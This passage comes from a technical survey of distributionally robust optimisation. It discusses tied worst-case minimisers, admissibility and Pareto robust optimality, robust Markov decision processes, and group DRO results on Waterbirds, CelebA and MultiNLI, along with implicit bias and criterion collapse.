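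A Wasserstein ball can also hide a tie that exists in the population, as the small term $\varepsilon x$ did in the earlier example. Wang constructs a case in which a decision $x$ between −1 and 1 has loss $\max\{x, 0\} - \xi x$ and the outcome $\xi$ is always 0, so every $x$ from −1 to 0 is optimal. A ball of radius $1/n$ allows the mean of $\xi$ to be as high as $1/n$, which adds up to $|x|/n$ to the expected loss of a negative $x$ and leaves $x = 0$ as the only robust minimiser.

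The decisions that drop out are still near-minimisers, since even $x = -1$ has an objective value only $1/n$ above the minimum. In general, reversing the chain of inequalities gives $R_n(\theta^*) \le \min_\theta R_n(\theta) + 2\Delta_n$ for every population minimiser $\theta^*$. Accepting every $\theta$ with $R_n(\theta)$ within $2\Delta_n$ of the minimum therefore recovers the whole tied set, so a unique minimiser on a finite sample is weak evidence that the population problem has only one.

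Other recent results have the same structure. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) shows that a robust objective converges uniformly in probability, and derives convergence of the optimal value from this. For problems with constraints, Wang and colleagues assume that some decision satisfies every constraint strictly. The estimated set of permitted decisions then converges to the true one in both directions, but the minimisers within it still converge only in the outer sense.

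For neural networks, Majumdar, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem*, prove a convergence theorem that does not require *identifiability*, the condition that different parameters give different models. They assume that:

- the training examples are independent draws from one distribution;
- the loss is continuous in the parameters for almost every example;
- a single function with finite expectation bounds the size of the loss for all parameters at once;
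- the parameter set is compact, and the estimated objective has an optimum for large enough samples.

Under these conditions, with probability one, every limit point of the optimal parameters reproduces the true label probabilities. Majumdar and colleagues check the conditions on the loss for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and Transformers, assuming a compact parameter set, inputs of finite average size, and continuous activation functions that grow at most linearly. For Transformers they can drop the assumption about input size, because layer normalisation bounds the output of each block.

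The theorem covers a narrower case than the title, which might suggest that ties are harmless in general. "Robust" here refers to a family of losses that resist mislabelled examples, with no maximum over distributions, and the theorem is written for the ordinary log-likelihood of a binary classifier. By definition, all members of the limiting set compute the same function, so the parameters can keep changing within it without affecting any prediction. This requires the model class to contain the true label probabilities and the data distribution to cover the input space, since expected loss doesn't constrain predictions where there are no data. The tied models in the three-group example compute different functions, so convergence to the set of tied models leaves the prediction at (0, 1) undetermined.

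The convergence theorem concerns exact optima, which training may not reach. Majumdar and colleagues claim only that the limit points of their training algorithm have zero gradient, provided the parameters stay bounded. They note that unconstrained gradient descent may violate this condition, though weight decay, which penalises large weights, can restore it in practice.

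## Are the tied models equally good?

All tied models carry the same worst-case guarantee, yet one of them can be better than another on some distributions and worse on none. The tied models of the three-group example include no such pair, because whatever a model gains on group B it loses on group C. If the modeller drops group C, that conflict disappears, and the worst-case risk becomes

$$R(\theta) = \max\{\,4 + \theta_1^2,\; (\theta_2 - 1)^2\,\}.$$

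It equals 4 when $\theta_1 = 0$ and $\theta_2$ lies anywhere from −1 to 3.

| $\theta_2$ (with $\theta_1 = 0$) | Prediction at (0, 1) | Risk on A | Risk on B | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The target on group B is always 1, and the model with $\theta_2 = 1$ predicts it exactly. This model has the lowest attainable risk on both groups, so it dominates every other model in the class and is the only admissible one. Ordinary training would find it, since it is the only minimiser of any weighted average of the group risks that gives both groups positive weight. Robust training might instead return the model that predicts −1 on group B, which has a risk of 4 there and no lower risk on group A.

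### Minimax rules and admissibility

Statistical decision theory, the field that Wald founded, calls a worst-case minimiser a minimax rule. One of its standard theorems says that a unique minimax rule is admissible. To prove it, suppose that $\theta^*$ is the only worst-case minimiser and that some $\theta'$ dominates it. Then for every $Q$ in the uncertainty set,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta'; z)] \le \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta^*; z)] \le v^*.$$

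The worst-case risk of $\theta'$ is therefore at most $v^*$, so $\theta'$ is also a worst-case minimiser. It has a strictly lower risk than $\theta^*$ on at least one distribution, so the two models are different and $\theta^*$ is not the unique minimiser.

The same proof covers neural networks whose tied parameter settings all compute the same function. If every worst-case minimiser has the same risk profile, none can dominate another, so all are admissible.

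When risk profiles differ, the inequality still implies that only a worst-case minimiser can dominate a worst-case minimiser, so a search for improvements can stay inside the tied set. With finitely many groups, the better model must have the same risk as the worse one on at least one binding group. Otherwise its worst-case risk would be lower, which is impossible because the worse model already minimises worst-case risk.

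At least one tied model is admissible under fairly mild conditions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves this for finitely many scenarios when the set of attainable risk profiles is compact. A model with the lowest sum of risks among the worst-case minimisers is admissible, because any model that dominated it would also be a worst-case minimiser and would have an even lower sum. The result can fail without compactness. If the model class in the two-group example excluded $\theta_2 = 1$ but kept every other value, each tied model would be dominated by another one closer to 1, and none would be admissible.

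### Testing a solution and improving it

Iancu and Trichakis (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, developed a version of admissibility for linear robust optimisation problems. A decision-maker chooses a plan $x$ from a set $X$ to maximise the lowest revenue, $\min_{p \in W} p^\top x$, where the uncertain prices $p$ lie in a set $W$. Linear inequalities define both sets. As Wei (2020) explains in *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods*, Iancu and Trichakis call a worst-case optimal plan $x$ *Pareto robustly optimal* if no other plan $\bar{x}$ in $X$ earns at least as much for every $p$ in $W$ and more for some $p$.

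Their test looks for a change $y$ to the plan that never loses money. It solves

$$\max_{y} \; \bar{p}^\top y \quad \text{subject to} \quad p^\top y \ge 0 \text{ for every } p \in W, \quad x + y \in X,$$

where $\bar{p}$ is a price vector in the relative interior of $W$, meaning that it does not lie on the edge of the set. Making no change is always allowed, so the optimal value is at least zero. If it is exactly zero, $x$ is Pareto robustly optimal. If it is positive, $x + y$ dominates $x$ and is itself Pareto robustly optimal.

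Suppose a farmer can plant up to one unit of each of two crops at no cost. The first crop sells for 1, and the second for anything from 0 to 1. The lowest revenue from a plan $x$ is $x_1$, so every plan with $x_1 = 1$ is worst-case optimal, including $(1, 0)$, which leaves the second crop unplanted. For this plan, with $\bar{p} = (1, \tfrac12)$, the test returns $y = (0, 1)$ and a value of ½, so the farmer should plant one unit of each crop.

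With the worst price, $\bar{p} = (1, 0)$, the test would have missed this, because both plans earn exactly 1 there. The price vector $\bar{p}$ must lie away from the edge of $W$ so that a line from any other point $p'$ in $W$ through $\bar{p}$ can be extended slightly to another point of $W$. Suppose a change gains money at $p'$ and never loses any in $W$. Since $\bar{p}$ is a weighted average of the line's two end points and revenue is linear in price, the gain at $\bar{p}$ is the same weighted average of a positive number and a number that is at least zero, so it is positive.

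The same reasoning supports a two-stage procedure that first solves the robust problem and then maximises $\bar{p}^\top x$ over all its optimal solutions. The result is Pareto robustly optimal, because any plan that dominated it would also be worst-case optimal and would earn more at $\bar{p}$, contradicting the second stage. Wei also describes a linear program that searches the whole tied set at once, varying both the plan and the change. Its optimal value is zero exactly when every worst-case optimal plan is Pareto robustly optimal.

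Because expected loss is linear in the distribution, the procedure also works for group mixtures. The modeller first finds the lowest worst-case risk $v^*$, then, among the models that achieve it, minimises a weighted average of the group risks, with positive weight on every group. In the two-group example, any such weights give $\theta_2 = 1$. The argument does not require convexity in $\theta$, but it requires both stages to reach an exact optimum, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

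For linear problems, the second stage is about as hard to solve as the robust problem itself. *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* reports numerical experiments in portfolio optimisation, inventory management and project management, in which Pareto robustly optimal solutions had a "significant potential upside" over those from classical methods. *Pareto Robust Optimization on Euclidean Vector Spaces* (Adelhütte, Biefel and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to other problems in which the uncertain quantities enter affinely. It proves that computing a Pareto robustly optimal solution remains tractable for robust semidefinite programs, whose unknown is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues.

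*Dan Iancu and Nikos Trichakis*, a citation from the operations research society INFORMS, describes this upside as coming "at no extra cost or downside". That holds only for distributions inside the uncertainty set. In the two-group example, the model with $\theta_2 = 1$ is admissible and dominates the one with $\theta_2 = -1$. But if users later supply data like the omitted group C, where the target is −1, the dominated model has a risk of 0 and the admissible one has a risk of 4.

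### Decisions that can wait for information

Admissibility also depends on which alternatives the problem allows. In *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens*, Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues (2022) study two-stage problems, where a solution consists of a decision $x$ made now and a rule $y(\cdot)$ that determines a second decision once the uncertain data are known. They call a worst-case optimal pair *Pareto adaptive robustly optimal* if no other worst-case optimal pair dominates it.

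Their introductory example is a simplified radiotherapy plan. Two parts of a tumour need doses $d_1$ and $d_2$, each between 50 and 60, and doctors learn the exact requirements only halfway through treatment. The dose in each stage must be between 20 and 40. Healthy tissue receives a fixed fraction of the total, so the aim is to keep the total low while meeting both requirements.

If the second dose cannot depend on the measurements, the total must be 60 in every scenario. All first doses from 20 to 40 are then equally good, and all pass the single-stage test. If the second dose can adapt, the best rule tops the treatment up to the larger requirement but never gives less than the minimum of 20, so a first dose of $x$ leads to a total of $\max\{20 + x, d_1, d_2\}$. A first dose of 30 or less never forces the total above the larger requirement, but a higher one can.

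| Required doses | Total if $x = 25$, adaptive rule | Total if $x = 35$, adaptive rule | Total if $x = 35$, fixed second dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 and 55 | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 55 | 60 |

The first dose of 35 is admissible among fixed plans but not among adaptive ones. In the mildest scenario, the plan that starts with 25 and adapts gives a total 17% lower than the fixed plan's, and the two plans have the same worst case.

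For linear two-stage problems with a compact feasible region, Bertsimas and colleagues prove that a Pareto adaptive robustly optimal first-stage decision exists, as does a piecewise linear rule with the same property. They assume that the effect of the second decision does not depend on the uncertain data. The proof uses Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes a variable from a system of inequalities by pairing each lower bound on it with each upper bound. Linear rules are sometimes enough to reach the best worst case, but the rule in the radiotherapy example has a kink, and a linear rule could not match it in every scenario. In their numerical study of facility location, exact or approximate Pareto adaptive robustly optimal solutions could do substantially better outside the worst case than ordinary worst-case optimal solutions or those that pass only the single-stage test.

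They also describe earlier evidence from De Ruiter, Brekelmans and den Hertog (2016), who studied a multi-stage production and inventory model that Ben-Tal and colleagues had introduced in 2004 and that had long been a standard example. De Ruiter and colleagues showed numerically that the model has several worst-case optimal solutions, whose performance differed considerably in other scenarios.

The idea of Pareto adaptive solutions came from a more detailed radiotherapy study, *Adjustable robust treatment-length optimization in radiation therapy* (ten Eikelder, Ajdari and colleagues, 2021). Doctors spread the total dose over several sessions, and the best number of sessions depends on how sensitive the tumour ($\tau$) and the nearby organ ($\rho$) are to large single doses. Mizuta and colleagues (2012) had shown that if the organ receives a fraction $\sigma$ of the tumour's dose, a single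 session does the least harm to the organ when $\tau \ge \sigma\rho$. Otherwise the doctors should use as many equal sessions as they can. Neither sensitivity is known exactly at the start, but a biomarker measurement during treatment can narrow the range of possible values.

Ten Eikelder and colleagues derive explicit rules for the sessions after the measurement. They find several plans with the same worst case but different results in other scenarios, and when the measurement is exact, their method returns undominated plans. They compare it with static and adaptive alternatives on data from lung cancer patients. With exact measurements, planning for both robustness and later adaptation was unnecessary, because there was enough room to adjust the treatment anyway. With inexact measurements, such planning helped most when avoiding an overdose to the organ was very important. If small overdoses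 were acceptable, a simpler method that planned for the expected sensitivities and re-optimised after the measurement could do better. They compared whole planning methods, so the results do not show how much a patient gains from replacing a dominated plan with an undominated one.

### A dominated policy in a robust Markov decision process

A Markov decision process describes an agent that repeatedly observes a state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state at random. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking actions. In the robust version, the agent does not know the rewards or transition probabilities, and it aims to maximise the lowest expected return over the candidate models.

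Grand-Clément proves that a worst-case optimal policy need not be Pareto optimal, using a counterexample with two actions and two candidate models. In model 1, action $a_1$ earns a return of 1 and moves the agent out of the starting state, while $a_2$ earns nothing and leaves it there. In model 2, $a_2$ earns a return of 4 and moves the agent out, while $a_1$ earns nothing and leaves it there. Future returns are discounted by half each period.

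| Policy while still in the starting state | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ every time | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_1$ twice, then $a_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a_1$ once, then $a_2$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $a_2$ once, then $a_1$ | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

No policy can earn more than 1 in model 1, so 1 is the best possible lowest return. Two policies in the table reach it, but one of them tries $a_1$ twice, which halves its return in model 2. The second try is wasted because an agent still in the starting state after the first can infer that model 2 is true. A worst-case optimal policy therefore need not be Pareto optimal. The converse also fails, since the policy that begins with $a_2$ is Pareto optimal but not worst-case optimal.

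The same example shows how a unique solution can be admissible in a small class of policies and dominated in a larger one. Suppose the agent must choose $a_1$ with the same probability $x$ whenever it is in the starting state. Its returns are then $2x/(1+x)$ in model 1 and $8(1-x)/(2-x)$ in model 2. The first rises with $x$ and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at $x \approx 0.87$, where both are about 0.93. This is the only worst-case optimal policy of its kind, so it is admissible among such policies by the theorem on unique minimax rules. But an agent that can remember what it has tried does better in both models by choosing $a_1$ once and then $a_2$.

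### Expected cost against sensitivity

Researchers also use the language of Pareto efficiency for a different comparison, in which the size of the uncertainty set changes. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem*, consider sets $\mathcal{Q}(\varepsilon)$ that contain only a nominal distribution $P$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ and grow with $\varepsilon$. Let $V(\varepsilon, x)$ be the worst-case expected cost of a decision $x$ over $\mathcal{Q}(\varepsilon)$, and let $f(x, Y)$ be its cost when the random outcome is $Y$. They define the *worst-case sensitivity* of $x$ as

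$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \downarrow 0} \frac{V(\varepsilon, x) - \mathbb{E}_P[f(x, Y)]}{g(\varepsilon)},$$

where $g$ is an increasing function that matches the rate at which the worst-case cost grows. Sensitivity measures how quickly the expected cost can rise when the nominal distribution is slightly wrong. For smooth $\phi$-divergence balls it is the standard deviation of the cost. For total variation, which limits how much probability can move from some outcomes to others, it is the gap between the highest and lowest possible costs.

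Rearranging the definition gives

$$V(\varepsilon, x) = \mathbb{E}_P[f(x, Y)] + g(\varepsilon)\,S(x) + \text{a smaller term}.$$

For small $\varepsilon$, minimising worst-case cost is therefore almost the same as minimising expected cost plus a penalty on sensitivity, and a larger set means a larger penalty. Suppose one stock level has an expected cost of 10 and a sensitivity of 4, and another has an expected cost of 11 and a sensitivity of 1. Ignoring the smaller term, the first has the lower worst-case cost when $g(\varepsilon)$ is below ⅓, and the second does when it is above ⅓. A manager who enlarges the set enough to switch to the second accepts an expected cost that is higher by 1 in return for less exposure to errors in the distribution. Gotoh and colleagues suggest choosing the size of the set from a plot of this trade-off. They also warn that different families of sets can lead to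 conflicting decisions, such as ordering more or ordering less.

In this trade-off, lowering the sensitivity raises the expected risk. Replacing a dominated model at a fixed set does not raise the expected risk under any distribution in that set. A model can be efficient in one of these senses but not the other. In the two-group example, let the nominal distribution mix A and B equally, and let the weight on A vary by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction. A tied model with risk $r$ on group B then has an expected risk of $(4 + r)/2$ and a sensitivity of $4 - r$, so a lower $r$ reduces the expected risk but increases the sensitivity.

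| $\theta_2$ | Expected risk at equal weights | Sensitivity | Worst-case risk, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | Worst-case risk, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.25 | 4 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The model with $\theta_2 = -1$ has zero sensitivity because it does equally badly on both groups. No other model with sensitivity as low has a lower expected risk, so it is efficient in mean and sensitivity, even though the model with $\theta_2 = 1$ is at least as good on each group. Low sensitivity can therefore come from raising the risk on an easy group without lowering it on any other. The robust objective avoids this for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, where its only minimiser is $\theta_2 = 1$. The tie appears when $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5 and the adversary can put all the weight on group A.

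### Ties between admissible models

Removing dominated models reduces the two-group tie to a single model, but it leaves the three-group tie untouched, since every model in that tie is admissible. The second-stage problem does return a single model there, but the answer depends on the weights. If groups B and C have positive weights $b$ and $c$, minimising the weighted average over the tied set gives

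$$\theta_2 = \frac{b - c}{b + c}.$$

Equal weights give 0, and weighting B three times as heavily as C gives 0.5. The modeller can obtain any value strictly between −1 and 1 by changing the weights. The end points are optimal only when one group has no weight. Dominance gives no reason to prefer one set of weights to another, so it does not determine whether the prediction at (0, 1) should be positive or negative.

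## Which tied model does neural-network training return?

A training algorithm starts from some initial parameters and changes them step by step, so the model it returns can depend on where it began. Subgradient descent on the three-group example is a simple case. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the highest risk and moves the parameters a short way down the slope of that group's risk. Suppose it starts at $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0.7$ with a step size of 0.1. The risks on A, B and C are 5, 0.09 and 2.89, so A is the worst group. The gradient of A's risk is $(2\theta_1, 0)$, and the update is

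$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 - 0.1 \cdot 2\theta_1 = 0.8\,\theta_1, \qquad \theta_2 \leftarrow \theta_2.$$

A's risk never falls below 4 and the risks on B and C do not change, so A remains the worst group throughout. After 20 steps $\theta_1$ is about 0.01 and $\theta_2$ is still 0.7. A run that starts at $\theta_2 = -0.7$ takes the same steps and ends with the opposite prediction at (0, 1). Both runs converge to exact worst-case minimisers, and the initialisation determines which one training returns.

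The step size can also affect which tied model training returns. When training starts at $\theta_2 = 2$, group C is the worst at first, and the algorithm lowers $\theta_2$ until group A becomes the worst. A longer step carries the algorithm further into the tied set before it stops.

| Start $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ | Step size | Final $\theta_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.7) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| (1, −0.7) | 0.1 | −0.7 |
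| (1, 2) | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| (1, 2) | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group instead of using only the worst group at each step. It multiplies each weight by an exponential function of the group's loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and then takes a weighted gradient step. Groups B and C therefore have some influence early on. In a version that computes every group's risk exactly, with equal starting weights and step sizes of 1 for the weights and 0.1 for the parameters, $\theta_2$ moves from 0.7 to about 0.66, or from −0.7 to about −0.66. After that, nearly all the weight is on A and $\theta_2$ stops moving.

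For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the average of the parameters over $T$ steps has an expected worst-case risk within a constant multiple of $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the minimum. This bound applies only to the value of the objective, so runs that end at 0.66 and −0.66 can both satisfy it.

### Networks that fit every training example

Large neural networks can often fit their whole training set. If the loss is never negative, a network with zero loss on every training example minimises both the average training risk and the worst-case training risk over groups, because both are zero. All such interpolating models are therefore tied under both objectives.

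The tie in the three-group example comes from slack on the easier groups. Interpolating models have no slack because they have zero training risk on every group. None dominates another, and they can differ only on inputs outside the training set. They therefore tie under any uncertainty set that only reweights training examples, but a Wasserstein ball can move examples to new inputs, where their losses may differ.

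Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, gets close to zero without reaching it, but a similar argument applies. If the average loss over all $n$ examples is $\varepsilon$, the average over a group of $n_g$ examples is at most $\varepsilon n / n_g$. For the smallest Waterbirds group (56 of 4,795 examples), an overall average loss of 0.0001 means the group's average loss is at most 0.0086.

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues tested what this means in practice. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that the model must classify by hair colour as blond or dark, and MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs for natural language inference. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs in CelebA show blond men. The smallest of the six groups in MultiNLI has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, and consists of pairs in which one sentence follows from the other despite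 the pair containing a negation word. They fine-tuned ResNet50, an image network, and BERT, a language model, with average-loss training and with group DRO.

| Training regime | Dataset | Worst-group test accuracy, average loss | Worst-group test accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
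| Strong weight penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Strong weight penalty | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

In the standard regime, every model correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in its worst group, so the failures were in generalisation. Group DRO did not help on CelebA or MultiNLI. It scored 17 points higher on Waterbirds, where the two procedures returned models that both classified every training example correctly but behaved quite differently on new photographs.

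The stronger penalty multiplied the default coefficient on the squared size of the weights by 10,000 for Waterbirds and by 1,000 for CelebA. At that strength, the weights needed to fit every example incur too large a penalty, so the network can fit some groups better only by fitting others worse. Average-loss training then fits the smallest group poorly, with a worst-group training accuracy of 35.7% on Waterbirds, whereas group DRO reaches 97.5%. Regularisation alone made the worst group's accuracy worse, but it helped when combined with the robust objective because the two objectives no longer had the same solutions. A stronger penalty didn't help BERT on MultiNLI, where the gain came from early stopping. With early stopping, group DRO's average test accuracy was 1 to 3 points below that of average-loss training.

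Even with a strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, so that training would give more weight to small groups. This raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA and from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, where average accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

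### Which interpolating model training reaches

Researchers call a training algorithm's built-in tendency towards some solutions its *implicit bias*. A linear model with three parameters shows why changing the weights on the examples may not affect it. Let the training set contain the input (1, 0, 1) with target 1 and the input (0, 1, 1) with target −1. Every interpolating model has the form

$$\theta = (1, -1, 0) + s\,(1, 1, -1)$$

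for some number $s$. With squared loss, the gradient on each example is a multiple of that example's input, and (1, 1, −1) is at right angles to both inputs. No weighting of the two examples can change $s$, so training ends with the value it started with. The prediction at the new input (0, 0, 1) is $-s$, so starting points with $s = 0.7$ and $s = -0.7$ lead to opposite answers, much as they did for $\theta_2$ in the three-group example.

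Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove the general version for any algorithm that minimises a weighted average of the example losses, even if the weights change at every step. Such algorithms include average-loss training, importance weighting (fixed weights that give each group equal influence), group DRO and DRO with a divergence ball. For a linear model with more parameters than examples, linearly independent training inputs and squared-error loss, they show that if the training loss goes to zero, the parameters converge to an interpolating model that depends only on the starting point and the training data. The weights affect the path, but the parameters always equal the starting point plus a linear combination of the training inputs, and only one point of that form fits all the data.

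Zhai and colleagues also prove that the training loss does go to zero if the learning rate is small enough and each example's weight converges to a positive limit. To illustrate, they trained linear models on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Average-loss training, importance weighting and group DRO converged to the same parameters. The theorem doesn't cover the three-group example because no model fits all of that example's data and the weights on B and C go to zero.

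They then extend the result to wide, fully connected networks with squared loss. If the last layer's weights start at zero, such a network stays close to a linear model throughout training. When two runs start from the same point and only one uses reweighting, the difference between their final outputs shrinks to zero as the width grows.

Classification with the logistic loss works differently because the loss never reaches zero at finite parameters. A linear classifier's parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. This direction does not depend on the example weights or the starting point. Zhai and colleagues cannot extend this result to wide networks without regularisation, because the linear approximation fails as the parameters grow.

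Weak regularisation changes the trained model little. For wide networks with squared loss and a penalty on distance from the starting point, a training loss below $\varepsilon$ keeps the outputs within an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of those of the unregularised average-loss model. Regularisation must therefore raise the training loss noticeably before reweighting can have much effect, which agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with strong penalties.

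The title's claim about "generalized reweighting" is broader than the theorems, which assume a linear model or a very wide network trained without early stopping. A practical ResNet50 learns new features and is trained for finitely many steps, so the 17-point gap on Waterbirds does not contradict them. Zhai and colleagues also discuss changes to the loss that make the limit depend on the example weights, such as replacing the logistic loss with one that falls more slowly for confident correct predictions. Because the limit depends on the starting point and the data, they also suggest data augmentation and pretraining on large datasets as ways to reach a better solution.

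### Robust solutions as reweighted averages

Even when a network cannot fit everything, the robust objective is closely related to average loss. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, prove that for finitely many distributions with differentiable risks, the average loss on some mixture of the distributions has zero gradient at any local minimum of the worst-case risk. Otherwise, a small step in some direction would lower every risk, and therefore the maximum. For infinitely many distributions, they need further conditions, including one that prevents probability from escaping to infinity.

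With convex losses, any point with zero gradient is a global minimum, so every robust solution also minimises average loss on a suitably reweighted dataset. This does not resolve a tie, as in the earlier case where group A was least favourable.

Without convexity, a point with zero gradient can be a maximum. Słowik and Bottou give an example with one parameter $w$ and risks close to $\tanh(1 + w)$ and $\tanh(1 - w)$. One rises with $w$ and the other falls, so the larger of the two is lowest at $w = 0$, where both are 0.76. Their equal mixture has zero gradient at $w = 0$ but falls on both sides, to about 0.48 at $w = 1$. Gradient descent on the mixture would therefore move away from $w = 0$, the robust solution, after any small disturbance. They suggest that this problem is less common in overparameterised networks, where training tends to follow paths with little negative curvature. However,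 they say a definitive statement needs more evidence.

They also prove a converse for *calibrated* problems, which subtract a constant from each distribution's risk before taking the maximum. Any local minimum $w^*$ of a mixture's average loss is a local minimum of the calibrated robust problem whose constants are the risks at $w^*$. The choice of constants therefore partly determines the solution. They argue that if every risk is near zero, rebalancing and robust training both lose their practical meaning, and regularisation determines which of the many near-zero-loss solutions training returns.

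Even when suitable weights exist, finding them may be as hard as solving the robust problem. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with training that samples each group equally often, tuning both on worst-group validation accuracy. Equal sampling did slightly worse than group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) and CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, while average-loss training reached 66.4% and group DRO reached 77.7%.

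### Divergence balls and criterion collapse

For some uncertainty sets, the robust objective ranks classifiers in the same order as average loss. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, study divergence balls with the zero-one loss, which counts mistakes. To do the most damage, the adversary moves weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones. Only the share of misclassified examples matters, so the worst-case error depends only on the ordinary error rate $e$. With the Pearson divergence, where $\phi(t) = (t-1)^2$, and a ball of radius $r$, it equals

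$$e + \sqrt{r\,e(1-e)}$$

until it reaches 1. For $r = 0.5$, a classifier with 10% errors has a worst-case error of 31%, and one with 20% errors has a worst-case error of 48%. The classifier with the lower average error always has the lower worst-case error, unless both have reached 1.

If the lowest worst-case error is below 1, the robust and ordinary problems have the same set of minimisers. The robust objective therefore gives the same value to two classifiers that make equally many mistakes on different examples. If the lowest worst-case error is 1, every classifier ties under the robust objective, including those that make many more errors than necessary.

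Hu and colleagues prove weaker results for the smoother losses used to train networks, such as cross-entropy. If the learner may use any prediction function and knows the true distribution, at least one robust solution makes the same predictions as the Bayes optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate on the training distribution. Every robust solution matches the Bayes classifier wherever that solution's worst-case distribution has probability mass, but solutions may differ elsewhere. For a model with a single numerical output, they also prove that every stationary point of the robust problem is a stationary point of average-loss training with a steeper loss, which grows faster on badly misclassified examples.

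These proofs rely on the adversary being able to weight each example separately. The equivalence fails with groups, because every example in a group must receive the same relative weight. In the four-model example, A has the lowest average risk and the highest worst-group risk. Hu and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on 50 random splits of each dataset, using a ball of radius 0.5. On the adult dataset, the error was 15.4% after training with an unrestricted ball and 15.3% after average-loss training. Under the worst shift in class proportions, both errors were 30.4%. Training that allowed only such shifts cut this to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error to 18.7%.

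*Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) defines *criterion collapse* as cases where optimising one measure guarantees optimality in another. With the zero-one loss, a classifier's error rate determines its whole distribution of losses, so many criteria collapse to the error rate. One is the tilted risk, which averages an exponential function of the loss and has the same minimisers as the error rate. Conditional value at risk, the average over the worst fraction of losses, can have additional minimisers. If it covers the worst 10% of cases and no classifier has an error rate below 10%, all classifiers tie at a value of 1.

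Smoother losses do not always prevent collapse. Holland proves that if the learner may use any function, minimisers of the tilted risk for a broad class of these losses also minimise the error rate. The proof excludes conditional value at risk, and the result can fail for a restricted model class. Holland's counterexample has three data points, one of them an outlier, and two linear classifiers. The first classifier is wrong only on the outlier, and the second is right only on the outlier. If the outlier has probability 0.1 and lies twice as far from the origin as the other points, the classifiers' average logistic losses are about 0.52 and 1.92 respectively, but their largest losses are about 4.0 and 2.1. Minimising only the largest loss therefore selects the second classifier, which is wrong 90% of the time.

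Holland also trained image classifiers on four datasets, with five trials per method, and tuned each method for validation accuracy. The tuned tilt was zero in every trial, so the tilted risk equalled the average loss. Test accuracy was nearly the same for all methods, but average test loss and the size of the parameters differed considerably. The two methods that stop lowering the loss once it reaches a chosen threshold tended to have much lower test loss. Holland proves that such methods can avoid collapse when the threshold is set suitably.

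### Worst-group gains in 2025 and 2026

Later work finds that group-robust training can still help, but less reliably than the 2019 figures suggest. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to label messages between patients and clinicians. On the three smaller models, standard group DRO gave a lower F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, than ordinary fine-tuning did. The average drop on the main labels was 1.9 points. Fodeh and colleagues attribute this partly to noisy loss estimates from small batches. Their version tracks each group's loss over many steps and gives extra weight only to groups that stay difficult, and it raised F1 on all four models. These results support changing the weighting algorithm, but do not show how much of the gain came from selecting a different near-minimiser.

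In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared group DRO with four other correction methods for image classifiers when data were scarce and spurious correlations were very strong. Methods based on explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and the other method that did not use explanations. They applied group DRO to an already trained, biased model, so the comparison does not test training with group DRO from the start. They also found that validation sets with very few minority examples made the choice of model and settings unreliable. This matters for ties because practitioners use validation accuracy to choose when to stop training and how strongly to regularise, and with so few examples, chance can determine those choices.

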